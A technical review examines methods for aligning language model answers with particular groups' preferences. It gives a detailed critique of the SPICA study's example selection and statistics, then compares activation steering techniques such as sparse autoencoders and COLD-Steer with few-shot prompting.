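Chen and colleagues asked people from four American groups to rate answers that GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B gave when prompted with examples of the rater's own group's preferences. The ratings show whether a group's members find an answer acceptable, which can't be learned from judge models and survey records that only show whether it resembles the group's views. The method, SPICA (Scenarios for Pluralistic In-Context Alignment), changes which of the group's examples go into the prompt, whereas PICACO searches for a better instruction.

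### Why the most similar example can be the wrong one

A developer with hundreds of rated examples usually puts only a few in each prompt and chooses them by text similarity. An embedding model turns each stored question and the user's new question into lists of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then calculates the cosine similarity between the new question's list and each stored one, which is the cosine of the angle between them when drawn as arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The program adds the examples with the highest scores to the prompt. *STAYKATE* (2024) describes a typical version of this procedure.

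Choosing examples that are similar to the question works well for factual questions. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) gave GPT-3 ten examples with each of 100 factual questions. GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the most similar examples and 31% with the least similar ones.

An example can match a question's topic without reflecting what a group cares about. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks, "Should I believe in God?" The bank of examples includes one question about the pros and cons of religion and another about lying to a friend to spare their feelings. Choosing by similarity would select the religion question for every group. But if a group mainly wants chatbots to stay out of personal decisions, the question about the friend would be more useful to the model, because its best-rated answer is a polite refusal.

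The paper distinguishes a group's values from its norms about which values matter most. Two groups may both want answers to be correct and respectful, but disagree about whether correctness or respect should take priority when an answer can't be both. A measure that compares only the wording of questions can't detect that difference.

### What a scenario bank contains

A scenario bank is a collection of questions, each with several possible responses and individual people's ratings of them. In the paper's notation, x is a question, y is one of its responses, and rₚ(x, y) is person p's rating. Chen and colleagues had the models write responses in five styles:

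- a polite refusal
- a short factual answer without opinions
- a detailed factual answer without opinions
- an answer that explores what people with different values would prefer
- an answer that makes a firm recommendation

Using the same five styles for every question makes ratings easier to interpret. If someone gives a response 2 out of 5, their other four ratings show whether it was a bad response or the best of five bad ones. The bank also stores each person's ratings separately, so a developer can later regroup the same people and collect new data only where there are gaps.

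Wu and Bodhwani point out that people giving preference data cannot choose a viewpoint that is missing from the candidate responses, and that limit applies here too. SPICA's five styles differ mostly in how forthcoming the answer is, not in which side it takes. When a response makes a firm recommendation, the model chooses what to recommend, so a conservative who gives it a low rating may dislike firm recommendations or may just dislike that one. Participants also rated each style separately from the response, which helps, but the bank may still contain no response that argues the group's own position.

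### Stability and contrast

SPICA adds two measures to text similarity. Both come from Jay Jackson's 1960 theory of social norms, which describes a norm by how widely a group shares it and how strongly its members feel about it.

Stability measures whether members of the group agree. For each response, it is minus the variance of the ratings across the n raters:

stability(x′, y) = −(1/n) × Σₚ [rₚ(x′, y) − r̄(x′, y)]²

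Here x′ is a stored scenario and r̄(x′, y) is the raters' average rating of response y. The scenario's stability is the average over its responses. Its highest possible value is 0, which means that everyone gave the same ratings.

Contrast measures whether each person has a clear preference among the responses. For each rater, it is the variance of that person's ratings across the m responses:

contrast(x′, p) = (1/m) × Σ_y [rₚ(x′, y) − r̄ₚ(x′)]²

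Here r̄ₚ(x′) is person p's average. The scenario's contrast is the average over its raters, and it is 0 when no rater prefers any response to another.

In an invented scenario, a parent asks whether to let a teenage son stop going to church, and two members of a group rate three responses.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Stability of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to advise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
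| Explains several views | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Recommends one course | 5 | 3 | −1 |

For the second response, the average is 4 and each rating is 1 away from it, so the variance is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The scenario's stability is (0 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.67. Rater 1's average is 3, so that person's contrast is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. Rater 2 gave the same three ratings in a different order, so Rater 2's contrast is also 2.67, and so is the scenario's. The two raters have strong preferences and agree completely about the refusal.

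### How SPICA ranks the scenarios

SPICA combines the three measures into one score:

score(x, x′) = w_d × d(x, x′) + w_s × stability(x′) + w_c × contrast(x′) + c

Here d is the text similarity between the new question x and the stored scenario x′. The scenarios with the lowest scores go into the prompt.

The weights come from a linear regression, separately for each group and model. The regression tries to predict how badly a scenario's ratings would mislead the model about the new question. The mismatch for a pair of questions is

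L = √( Σ_y [r(x, y) − r(x′, y)]² )

where y runs over the response styles. If a group rates refusals highly for both questions and recommendations poorly for both, L is small. Because higher similarity, stability and contrast should all mean a smaller mismatch, most of the weights came out negative.

Suppose, for example, that the weights are −0.2 for similarity, −0.3 for stability and −0.1 for contrast. The table compares the church scenario with two others that resemble the new question more closely. It leaves out c, which is the same for every scenario.

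| Scenario | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Similarity | Stability | Contrast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church question | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 5, 3 | 0.6 | −0.67 | 2.67 | −0.19 |
| Raters nearly indifferent | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 0.8 | −0.08 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Raters opposed | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 3, 1 | 0.8 | −2.67 | 2.67 | 0.37 |

Similarity alone would pick either of the last two. SPICA picks the church question, because its raters had clear preferences and largely shared them.

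A scenario with good values for stability and contrast gets the same bonus whatever the user asks. If these two measures have large weights, the same few scenarios could appear in prompts about very different subjects. In some cases, the regression for the non-religious groups gave similarity a positive weight, which means that SPICA ranked examples higher when they were *less* like the user's question. Chen and colleagues suggest that these groups may see less in common between different religious topics. The positive weight could also be due to noise in the ratings.

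### Who rated what

The questions came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models. Chen and colleagues used only conversations that started from a prompt to discuss values or controversy, because the others were mostly simple requests for information. They put 360 questions in the scenario bank, used 150 to tune the weights and choose a prompt format, and kept 75 for the final test.

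The four groups were religious Democrats, non-religious Democrats, religious Republicans and non-religious Republicans. People counted as religious if they reported taking part in religious activities regularly. All participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and the researchers warn that the participants were not representative samples of these groups.

The method's ratings come from 544 people, who each judged responses to 15 questions for appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5. That makes 8,160 sets of ratings, exactly two for each combination of question, group and model. Two people are very few for estimating a variance. Suppose half of a group would rate a response 1 and the other half would rate it 5. Two randomly chosen members would agree half the time, and the response would then appear perfectly stable even though the group is as divided as the scale allows.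 Averaging over five responses helps less than it might, because the same two people rated all five.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling as one remedy for small groups. It pulls an estimate based on few raters towards the average for similar cases. This would make the stability scores less erratic, but pooling across groups could also hide what is distinctive about a minority.

### Better-matched examples

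SPICA retrieved scenarios whose ratings were closer to the group's ratings of the new question. In the first version of the paper, which Chen and colleagues released in November 2024, average error fell from 1.60 to 1.42 for GPT-4o and from 1.60 to 1.44 for Llama-3-8B.

This is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers measured the error on the same 150 questions they had used to tune the weights. The error measure also favours stable scenarios automatically, because it averages over all pairs of raters. Suppose both raters give 4 to a response to the new question. A stored scenario with ratings of 4 and 4 has no error, while one with ratings of 3 and 5 is off by 1 in every pair, even though both scenarios average 4. But the prompt includes only which responses had the best or worst averages, so it leaves out the disagreement that SPICA was designed to avoid.

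### Four ways to show an example

Once SPICA has chosen its scenarios, the prompt can show either the text of a response or an instruction that describes its style, and either the best-rated option alone or the best and the worst together. In a separate test, 240 people rated answers from all four formats. Each figure below is a person's rating of the aligned answer minus the same person's rating of a control, an answer from the same model without any examples.

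| Format | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best style, as an instruction | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Best and worst styles, as instructions | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Best response | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Best and worst responses | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On GPT-4o, the contrasting pair of responses did best, a statistically significant result (p = 0.030). No format reliably helped Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues chose the single instruction and the contrasting responses for the final test.

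### What the groups thought of the answers

The final test had 120 participants. A third rated answers based on all four groups' preferences together. The other 80 rated answers aligned to their own group, with about ten people for each combination of group and model. The baseline chose examples by text similarity alone. These are the results for GPT-4o, again as changes from the control.

| Group | Similarity retrieval | SPICA with an instruction | SPICA with contrasting responses |
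|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| All four groups | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

With similarity retrieval, both Democratic groups preferred the aligned answers, but both Republican groups preferred the control. With SPICA and contrasting responses, every group preferred the aligned answers, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 points. Both Republican groups rated these answers 0.16 points higher than the baseline's.

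However, the non-religious Democrats' gain fell from +0.13 to +0.05. The paper emphasises that SPICA benefited all groups, which is true compared with no alignment. Compared with similarity retrieval, two groups did better, one did worse and one stayed about the same. On these figures, a developer who cares most about the worst-off group should still prefer SPICA, but non-religious Democrats would have reason to object.

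Each group's prompt contained only that group's preferences, so dilution by other groups' preferences does not explain the unequal baseline. One party's members were still less satisfied with the answers than when the prompt contained no examples.

Chen and colleagues connect the result to earlier findings that many language models favour liberal values, and describe Republicans as a group that alignment has traditionally served badly. If this liberal leaning were the only factor, Republicans would have the most to gain from their own group's examples, yet similarity retrieval left them worse off. Perhaps GPT-4o follows examples more readily when they agree with its training, as the tests of models' priors would suggest. The study can't confirm this, because it didn't measure how closely the answers followed the examples.

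### How much weight the result can bear

The effects are small. The published averages are consistent with nine or ten raters per group, each judging answers to 15 questions. For the non-religious Republicans, that makes 135 ratings per method. Compared with the control, their ratings totaled 15 points lower for the similarity-based answers and 7 points higher for SPICA's. The 22-point difference between the two methods equals one extra point on about one answer in six.

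These results are also statistically fragile. Over all four groups, no method was significantly better than another. The improvement over the baseline was significant for non-religious Republicans (p = 0.044) and just missed the usual threshold for religious Republicans (p = 0.051). A standard correction for testing four groups would require a p-value below 0.0125, and both values are well above that. Nine people supplied all 135 ratings, so the test also overstated the evidence if it treated the ratings as independent. The paper reports that the groups' gains no longer differed significantly under SPICA, but with so few raters this doesn't show that the groups benefited equally.

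A more basic problem is that the comparison changed both the retrieval method and the prompt format. The baseline prompt showed only the best-rated response, whereas SPICA's better version showed the best and the worst. In the earlier format test, which used SPICA's retrieval throughout, adding the worst response raised the ratings of religious Republicans by 0.15 points and those of non-religious Republicans by 0.20. SPICA's gain over the baseline in the final test was about the same size, at 0.16 points, so the change in format could account for much of it.

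The contrasting format could therefore explain the whole improvement. Two other results support this explanation. SPICA with an instruction also used the new retrieval, but its average gain was no larger than the baseline's. Retrieval also didn't improve most for the groups whose ratings rose most. Error fell by 0.26 for religious Democrats, who rated the answers no higher than before, and by only 0.09 for non-religious Republicans, who had the one significant gain. Testing similarity retrieval with contrasting responses would show whether the format explains the improvement, and a developer can try that combination without SPICA's extra ratings of every style.

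The results for Llama-3-8B were inconclusive. The average change from the control was −0.05 with similarity retrieval, −0.11 with SPICA's instruction and +0.005 with contrasting responses, and none of these methods differed significantly from the others. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to generalise from the examples. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones might respond quite differently.

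### Answers aligned to everyone

Forty participants rated answers from prompts that treated all four groups as one. SPICA's retrieval added little in this setting. On GPT-4o, the gains over the control were 0.07 with similarity retrieval, 0.11 with SPICA's instruction and 0.05 with contrasting responses. On Llama-3-8B, similarity retrieval had the largest gain, 0.20. The researchers expected SPICA's retrieval to add little because people who disagree share few norms that its stability measure can detect.

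These ratings provide no evidence that people preferred answers aligned to their own group over answers aligned to everyone's pooled preferences. On GPT-4o, the best group-specific method scored +0.07, no higher than plain similarity retrieval with pooled preferences. On Llama-3-8B, the pooled answers did clearly better than any group-specific ones. The comparison is rough, because different people rated the two kinds of answer and only about five per group and model rated the pooled ones.

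Participants also did not rate answers aligned to a different group. Steerable pluralism requires the examples to steer answers towards a particular group, but if Republicans had liked the answers from the Democrats' prompt just as much, the examples would only have improved the answers in general. Showing every participant answers from all four prompts, in random order, would distinguish steering from general improvement.

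### The worry about echo chambers

Chen and colleagues worry that if the method worked well, tools that reflect each group's values could become self-reinforcing echo chambers. In the first version of their paper, they warn that groups could be happier but society more fragmented. They chose party and religion because these divide opinion and because Prolific could recruit such participants, not because they recommend aligning models along those lines. They want pluralistic alignment alongside collective processes for finding common ground.

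The study didn't test for such effects, and ratings of single answers would be unlikely to reveal them. The sycophancy experiments by Zhao and colleagues offer a little related evidence. In the Reddit disputes, all four models were more affirming towards Democrats than towards Republicans, by 0.16 to 0.40 points, when the persona line named the user's party. It's unclear whether SPICA's examples would have a similar effect. If they did, a rating of appropriateness might reward a model for taking the user's side.

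### Later evidence from people

Searches found no replication of SPICA. Wu and Bodhwani list it among methods for steering towards subgroups in their survey of work up to October 2026, but they cite no replication either. They also ask researchers who make claims about subgroups to report how many people each estimate is based on and how uncertain it is. That information would have made SPICA's small gains easier to judge.

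The closest parallel to SPICA is a judge-rated test by Mahbub and colleagues, in which examples helped Republican and Independent personas more than Democratic ones. That agrees with SPICA's larger gains for Republicans, but no Republican rated the answers in Mahbub's test. People did compare pluralistic methods in pairs for *VISPA*, but *VISPA* steers by values rather than by a group's own ratings.

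*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) provides better evidence for SPICA's premise that groups rate the same answers differently. Conservative participants rated responses as 28% more sensitive than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 58% more sensitive than white participants did. These percentages come from a model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale. The analysis also accounted for some participants rating more generously than others, which would be a useful adjustment for SPICA's data too.

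A model doesn't yet seem able to replace the human raters, though that would make larger studies cheap. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked a model to rate images as a member of a particular demographic group would, such as an Asian woman from Generation X. The model's ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.23 with those of real people in the group, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship. Without the demographic description, the correlation was 0.02.

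## Experiments that compare activation steering with examples in the prompt

Most of the methods tested so far change the prompt. Activation steering instead uses a group's examples to calculate a vector, then adds that vector to the model's activations while the model answers. The examples take up no space in the prompt, and their order doesn't matter. Two studies used steering to match the opinions of different groups, but neither compared it fairly with a few-shot prompt. In broader tests, prompting has mostly worked better than steering.

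### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in layers, and each token's activation at a layer is a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so moving an activation in a concept's direction makes that concept more prominent in the output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) notes that the hypothesis is somewhat contested, but most steering methods rely on it.

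The simplest method, difference in means, has four steps:

1. Collect texts that show a contrast, such as a question followed by an answer that a group liked and the same question followed by one it disliked.
2. Run the model on each text separately and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average activation for the disliked answers from the average for the liked ones. The result is the steering vector, v.
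4. When a user asks a new question, multiply v by a strength α and add it to the activation h at that layer: h′ = h + αv.

The developer usually finds the layer and the strength by trial and error.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is high when an answer favours family duty, and the second is high when the answer gives detailed reasons. Subtracting the disliked answer's activation from the liked answer's gives (2, 1) for every example from group A and (−2, 1) for every example from group B. Both groups want detailed reasons, but they disagree about family duty.

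| Examples used | Steering vector | Effect on family duty | Effect on detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from A and 2 from B | (1.2, 1) | More | More |
| 5 from A and 5 from B | (0, 1) | None | More |
| Only A | (2, 1) | More | More |
| Only B | (−2, 1) | Less | More |

In the first row, the average for family duty is (8 × 2 − 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2. Shuffling the ten examples doesn't change this average, which removes the order sensitivity of few-shot prompts but not the dilution. The pooled vector still pushes answers towards family duty, which is the wrong direction for group B, and B's two examples only weaken the push. Balancing the examples doesn't help B either, because the two groups' preferences then cancel out and only their shared taste for detail remains.

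The remedy is to use a separate steering vector for each group. As with separate prompts, someone must decide which vector each user gets, and a small group's vector may be based on very few examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

Real activations are harder to read than this example, because a single number in the list usually responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates an activation into a much longer list, in which most numbers are zero and each of the others ideally stands for one concept. Jørgensen and Hansen give its standard form:

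z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

Here x is the activation, z is the long list of "features", and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x from them. The function σ sets weak features to zero, and the autoencoder learns the numbers in W and b. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty for each nonzero feature, which encourages the autoencoder to represent every activation with few features.

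A researcher can then increase one feature, convert the list back into an activation and let the model continue from there. But the autoencoder isn't trained to find particular concepts, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means. If they label a feature incorrectly, the researcher will steer the model in the wrong direction.

### Steering with fifty samples

Luo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders without having to label the features. For each perspective a, they ran the model on a question with that perspective's written feedback, c_a, in the prompt, and again without it. They translated both activations into features and averaged the differences over N questions:

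s_a = (1/N) × Σ [enc(f(x | c_a)) − enc(f(x))]

The function f gives the activation at the chosen layer, and enc is the autoencoder's encoder. The vector s_a is the change that the feedback caused in the model's features, and adding it when the model answers later questions should have a similar effect without any feedback. Fifty samples worked as well as larger sets of up to 150. The vector can contain only the feedback's effect on the model, so it probably won't help if the model misread or ignored the feedback.

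The tests used versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B without instruction training, on three tasks:

- GlobalOpinionQA asks for the survey answers of people in a named country. The feedback came from language models trained to represent different communities, such as right-leaning Reddit users.
- Legal Hate Speech asks whether a post breaks a given policy. The feedback consisted of five policies drawn from human rights law, social media rules and criminal law.
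- Misinformation with Legal Consequences asks whether a claim is misinformation. The feedback consisted of comments by three legal annotators.

The few-shot prompt contained three random examples and reflected only one annotator's view. In the "full feedback" setting, the model received feedback from every perspective on the same question it had to answer, and a formula called pluralistic decoding merged the resulting predictions. The first table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey answers, where lower is better.

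| Setting | GlobalOpinionQA, Llama | GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| No examples or feedback | 0.345 | 0.414 |
| Few-shot prompt | 0.347 | 0.290 |
| Steering | 0.291 | 0.289 |
| Steering with pluralistic decoding | 0.291 | 0.318 |
| Full feedback with pluralistic decoding | 0.245 | 0.239 |

The second gives F1 scores out of 100 for finding the hateful posts and the misinformation, where higher is better.

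| Setting | Hate speech, Llama | Hate speech, Gemma | Misinformation, Llama | Misinformation, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or feedback | 15.3 | 36.8 | 16.1 | 12.6 |
| Few-shot prompt | 33.0 | 46.3 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Steering | 30.4 | 21.4 | 16.9 | 17.8 |
| Steering with pluralistic decoding | 28.9 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| Full feedback with pluralistic decoding | 23.7 | 77.7 | 18.7 | 18.9 |

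On the opinion survey, steering clearly beat the few-shot prompt on Llama and tied with it on Gemma, but the tie is misleading. Luo and colleagues also scored how often each setting picked the country's most common answer, and Gemma scored 42.4 out of 100 with steering and 1.2 with the few-shot prompt. Random guessing would score far higher than 1.2, so something probably went wrong with the way Gemma answered that prompt, and its Jensen-Shannon distance doesn't reflect the problem.

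On hate speech, the few-shot prompt beat steering on both models. On Llama, it had the best score of any setting, and further tests raised that score to 52.5 with five examples and 53.8 with ten. On Gemma, steering did worse than using neither examples nor steering. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which describes steering as a consistent improvement over both baselines. Luo and colleagues suspect that the hateful posts share word patterns that a model can learn from a few examples without understanding the policies, but they didn't test this explanation.

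Steering did better on misinformation, where it beat prompting with three examples on both models. Llama's few-shot score rose from 7.4 with three examples to 14.9 with five, close to steering's 16.9, but fell to 11.5 with ten.

None of these comparisons gave the two methods the same information. The steering vectors were computed from 50 samples for each perspective, and the steering setting averaged the model's predictions over all perspectives. The few-shot prompt had three examples and one perspective. A fairer test would give each perspective its own prompt with as many examples as fit, and average the predictions in the same way.

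Some evidence suggests that the vectors captured differences between perspectives. On Llama, the vector for the strictest legal definition of hate speech, advocating genocide, produced the most "no" answers, and the vector for one social media policy produced the most "yes" answers. But the other three gave results similar to one another despite their different definitions. The best layer depended on the task, the model and the individual vector. On Gemma, layers 30 and 31 were the worst choices for the right-leaning Reddit and Asian culture vectors, while on Llama those layers gave the best survey results. A developer serving many groups might therefore have to tune each vector separately, which requires extra data from every group.

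### What pluralistic decoding does

Pluralistic decoding merges the predictions that the model makes under each perspective's feedback:

p(x | A) = softmax( Σₐ H(pₐ) × [(1 + α) log pₐ − α log p₀] )

For each possible next token, pₐ is its probability with perspective a's feedback and p₀ is its probability without feedback. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.2. The bracketed term amplifies whatever the feedback changed, which should help a minority whose view differs from the model's default. H is the entropy of each prediction, the same measure of spread that Lu and colleagues used to choose example orders. H gives more weight to perspectives whose predictions are uncertain. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities that add up to one.

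That weighting could harm a small group with a firm view. Suppose the model has no default preference between "yes" and "no". With group A's feedback it gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, and with group B's it gives "yes" 0.99. A plain average is 0.695. Pluralistic decoding gives "yes" slightly less than 0.5, so B's strong support for "yes" does not outweigh A's mild preference for "no". This happens because B's near-certain prediction has an entropy of 0.056, compared with 0.673 for A's.

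The full-feedback setting had the best opinion-survey results on both models, but it's unclear how much the formula contributed, because this setting also gave the model information that the others lacked. In the two legal tasks, for example, the model could read annotators' comments on the post or claim in question. The published results don't include full feedback with plain averaging, which would separate the two effects. Luo and colleagues mention that pluralistic decoding didn't change the output significantly in preliminary experiments, so most of the gain probably came from the feedback.

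Adding pluralistic decoding to steering didn't help. It left Llama's distance on the opinion survey unchanged and made Gemma's worse. Luo and colleagues suspect that steering had already pushed the activations too far from those that occurred in training. Steering also produced more nonsensical output than pluralistic decoding alone.

### Steering by a simulated training step

*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) finds the vector differently, by estimating how one step of training on the examples would change the model's activations. It then adds that change to the activations without training the model.

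The loss L measures how badly the model predicts the answers in the examples, and its gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A training step moves the parameters θ the opposite way. For N examples and a step of size η, the activation Z for a new question x would change by

ΔZ(x) = Z(x; θ − (η/N) Σᵢ ∇_θ Lᵢ) − Z(x; θ)

The paper offers two approximations. The kernel form is

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ κ(x, xᵢ) ∇_Z Lᵢ

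where ∇_Z Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the activation, and κ says how much training on that example would affect the new question. Sharma and Trivedi set κ to 1 for every pair. The result is an average over the examples that is the same for every question, so it works like an ordinary steering vector. They show that difference in means is a special case of this formula with a particular loss.

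The finite-difference form runs the new question through the model twice, once with its normal parameters and once with parameters shifted slightly along the summed gradient. It then scales up the difference between the two activations. This produces a different vector for each question but requires much more memory, because in the worst case the developer must store a change for every parameter.

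Both forms add up the examples' gradients, so the order of the examples has no effect. For the same reason, examples pooled from two groups would favour the larger group, as in the two-number example.

Sharma and Trivedi tested the method on groups by steering Llama-2-7B-chat towards the answers that eight American demographic groups gave in OpinionQA, using ten examples per group. The table shows four of the groups.

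| Group | KL, no steering | KL, kernel form | Total variation, no steering | Total variation, kernel form | Total variation, finite difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black respondents | 2.43 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Hispanic respondents | 2.14 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Democrats | 2.45 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Republicans | 2.38 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

The kernel form improved both measures for all eight groups. It also beat a vector trained on the same examples. For Black respondents, that vector lowered the KL divergence to 1.67 and the total variation distance to 0.53. According to the paper's text, total variation fell below 0.4, but the lowest value in its results is 0.40, for Hispanic respondents.

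The large fall in KL divergence overstates the improvement. KL divergence is very high when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people choose. If people split evenly between two answers and the model gives them 99% and 1%, the divergence is 1.61. Moving the model to 90% and 10% cuts the divergence by two-thirds, to 0.51, but total variation only falls from 0.49 to 0.40. Similarly, the steered Llama model was less extreme, but about 46 of every 100 answers would still have to change to match Black respondents.

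A vector that only made the model less certain could have produced much of this gain. The improvements were similar for Democrats and Republicans, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Testing each group's vector on the other groups would show whether the vectors contain anything specific to a group.

The finite-difference form increased total variation for every group, so by that measure it was worse than no steering. Sharma and Trivedi call the cause an open question. They suggest that the loss for this task may be sensitive to changes smaller than the shift they used, but a shift a thousand times smaller didn't help.

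### COLD-Steer against examples in the prompt

The opinion results have no few-shot baseline, so they don't show whether the same ten examples would have worked as well in the prompt. Sharma and Trivedi made that comparison on seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy, where the model had to choose between two answers. The figures below are simple averages of Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracies when the examples showed both a desired and an undesired answer.

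| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 62% |
| 10 examples in the prompt | 56% |
| Difference in means, 50 examples | 72% |
| COLD-Steer, kernel form, 50 examples | 63% |
| COLD-Steer, finite difference, 50 examples | 84% |

The finite-difference form of COLD-Steer beat the few-shot prompt on all seven behaviours. The prompt contained only ten examples because fifty didn't fit in the model's context window. This imbalance may not explain the gap, because for most behaviours, COLD-Steer's accuracy on a related Llama-2 model barely depended on the number of examples. But the few-shot prompt was a weak baseline, since it made Llama-2-7B-chat less accurate on four of the seven behaviours than it was with no examples. A newer model with a longer context window might use the examples much better.

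The form that worked best on behaviours failed on opinions, and the kernel form, which did best on opinions, hardly changed the behaviours. A developer therefore can't take the 84% as evidence that COLD-Steer would represent a group well.

The gains also shrank when the model had to write its own answers. On the hallucination task, finite difference raised accuracy at choosing the target answer from 70% to 96%, while a judge model's score for free text rose only from 2.98 to 3.32 out of 10. Sharma and Trivedi think that free-text examples would work better than multiple-choice ones.

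Steering is faster. With a few-shot prompt, the model has to read all the examples again for each question, and in these tests prompting took about twice as long as the kernel form.

### Tests in which prompting wins

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison. They had two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, follow ordinary instructions while including one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in each response. A judge model separately scored each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

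| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Steering involved a trade-off, as stronger vectors consistently made the models worse at following the instruction. The gap between the prompt and difference in means was also wider on the larger model. The prompt's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to almost 1.1 on the larger one, while the scores for difference in means stayed between 0.16 and 0.32.

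The winning prompt was an instruction that another language model had written, not a set of examples, so the result is limited evidence about preference examples. Such examples are most useful when nobody can state a group's outlook in a sentence or two, but every concept in *AxBench* began as a short description. Sharma and Trivedi left the benchmark out of their own tests, arguing that examples can't represent its task well.

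*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared activation steering with prompting, with and without examples, on personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Prompting did better overall, and adding examples improved it further. Steering matched or beat prompting at the coarsest level but fell well behind as the target became more specific. If values behave similarly, a steering vector might make a model more conservative in general but fail to reproduce what one conservative community thinks about a particular question.

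Two papers from May 2026 report better results for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underestimates sparse autoencoders because of how it labeled their features. *AxBench* used labels generated by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the topic tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, their features then performed about as well as the LoRA result in *AxBench*, which is a large improvement, but prompting still did better. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

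*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) studies why prompts work better than activation steering. A prompt strongly changes the activations of some tokens and barely affects others, and popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte's method is trained to imitate the effect of a prompt, and it estimates a separate steering strength for each token. They report that it outperforms existing steering methods and compares favourably with prompting on *AxBench* and on steering towards personas. But if a model's answers don't suit group B even with a good prompt, a method trained to imitate that prompt will probably produce unsuitable answers too.

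It is uncertain how these results apply to the leading models of 2026. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) stress-tests steering methods on six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Searches found no study that compares group steering vectors with preference examples on a model larger than Gemma-2-9B. Outside researchers can't easily run such a test on closed models.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

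A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many individual questions. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 datasets, each for a different behaviour. For every behaviour, the effect varied widely between inputs, and on several datasets the vector produced the opposite of the intended behaviour for almost half of the inputs.

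*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on the same problem, reviews those results. Part of the unreliability came from the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Results for the two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, were also strongly correlated, so a behaviour that is hard to steer in one model may be hard to steer in another. Vectors generalised best when the model already showed the target behaviour without steering. The method therefore seems least dependable for minorities whose views differ from the model's defaults, although they need it most.

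*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt for producing the contrasting activations. All seven had the desired effect on average, but individual results varied greatly and were often the opposite of what was intended. No type was clearly best. Steering worked better when the activation differences from individual training examples pointed in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity.

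A developer could use this finding as a check before steering. In the two-number example, the cosine similarity between group A's difference and group B's is (2 × −2 + 1 × 1) / 5 = −0.6, a clear sign that they should not be pooled. The check could also show when a single group's members disagree too much to share a vector. However, it could miss a minority's disagreement, since a set with eight examples from A and two from B would still look fairly consistent overall.

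### Personal vectors and side effects

If a group is too varied for one vector, a developer could give each person their own vector. *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares personal vectors with a population vector on Llama-3.1-8B. The data came from PRISM, the conversation dataset that Chen and colleagues also used. The population vector was the difference in means between preferred and rejected responses in 200 pairs.

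To make the personal vectors, Diaconescu calculated directions for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats, and combined them with different weights for each user. One version set the weights from the toxicity of responses the user disliked. The other, the "ideal-point" version, learned them from users' choices between responses.

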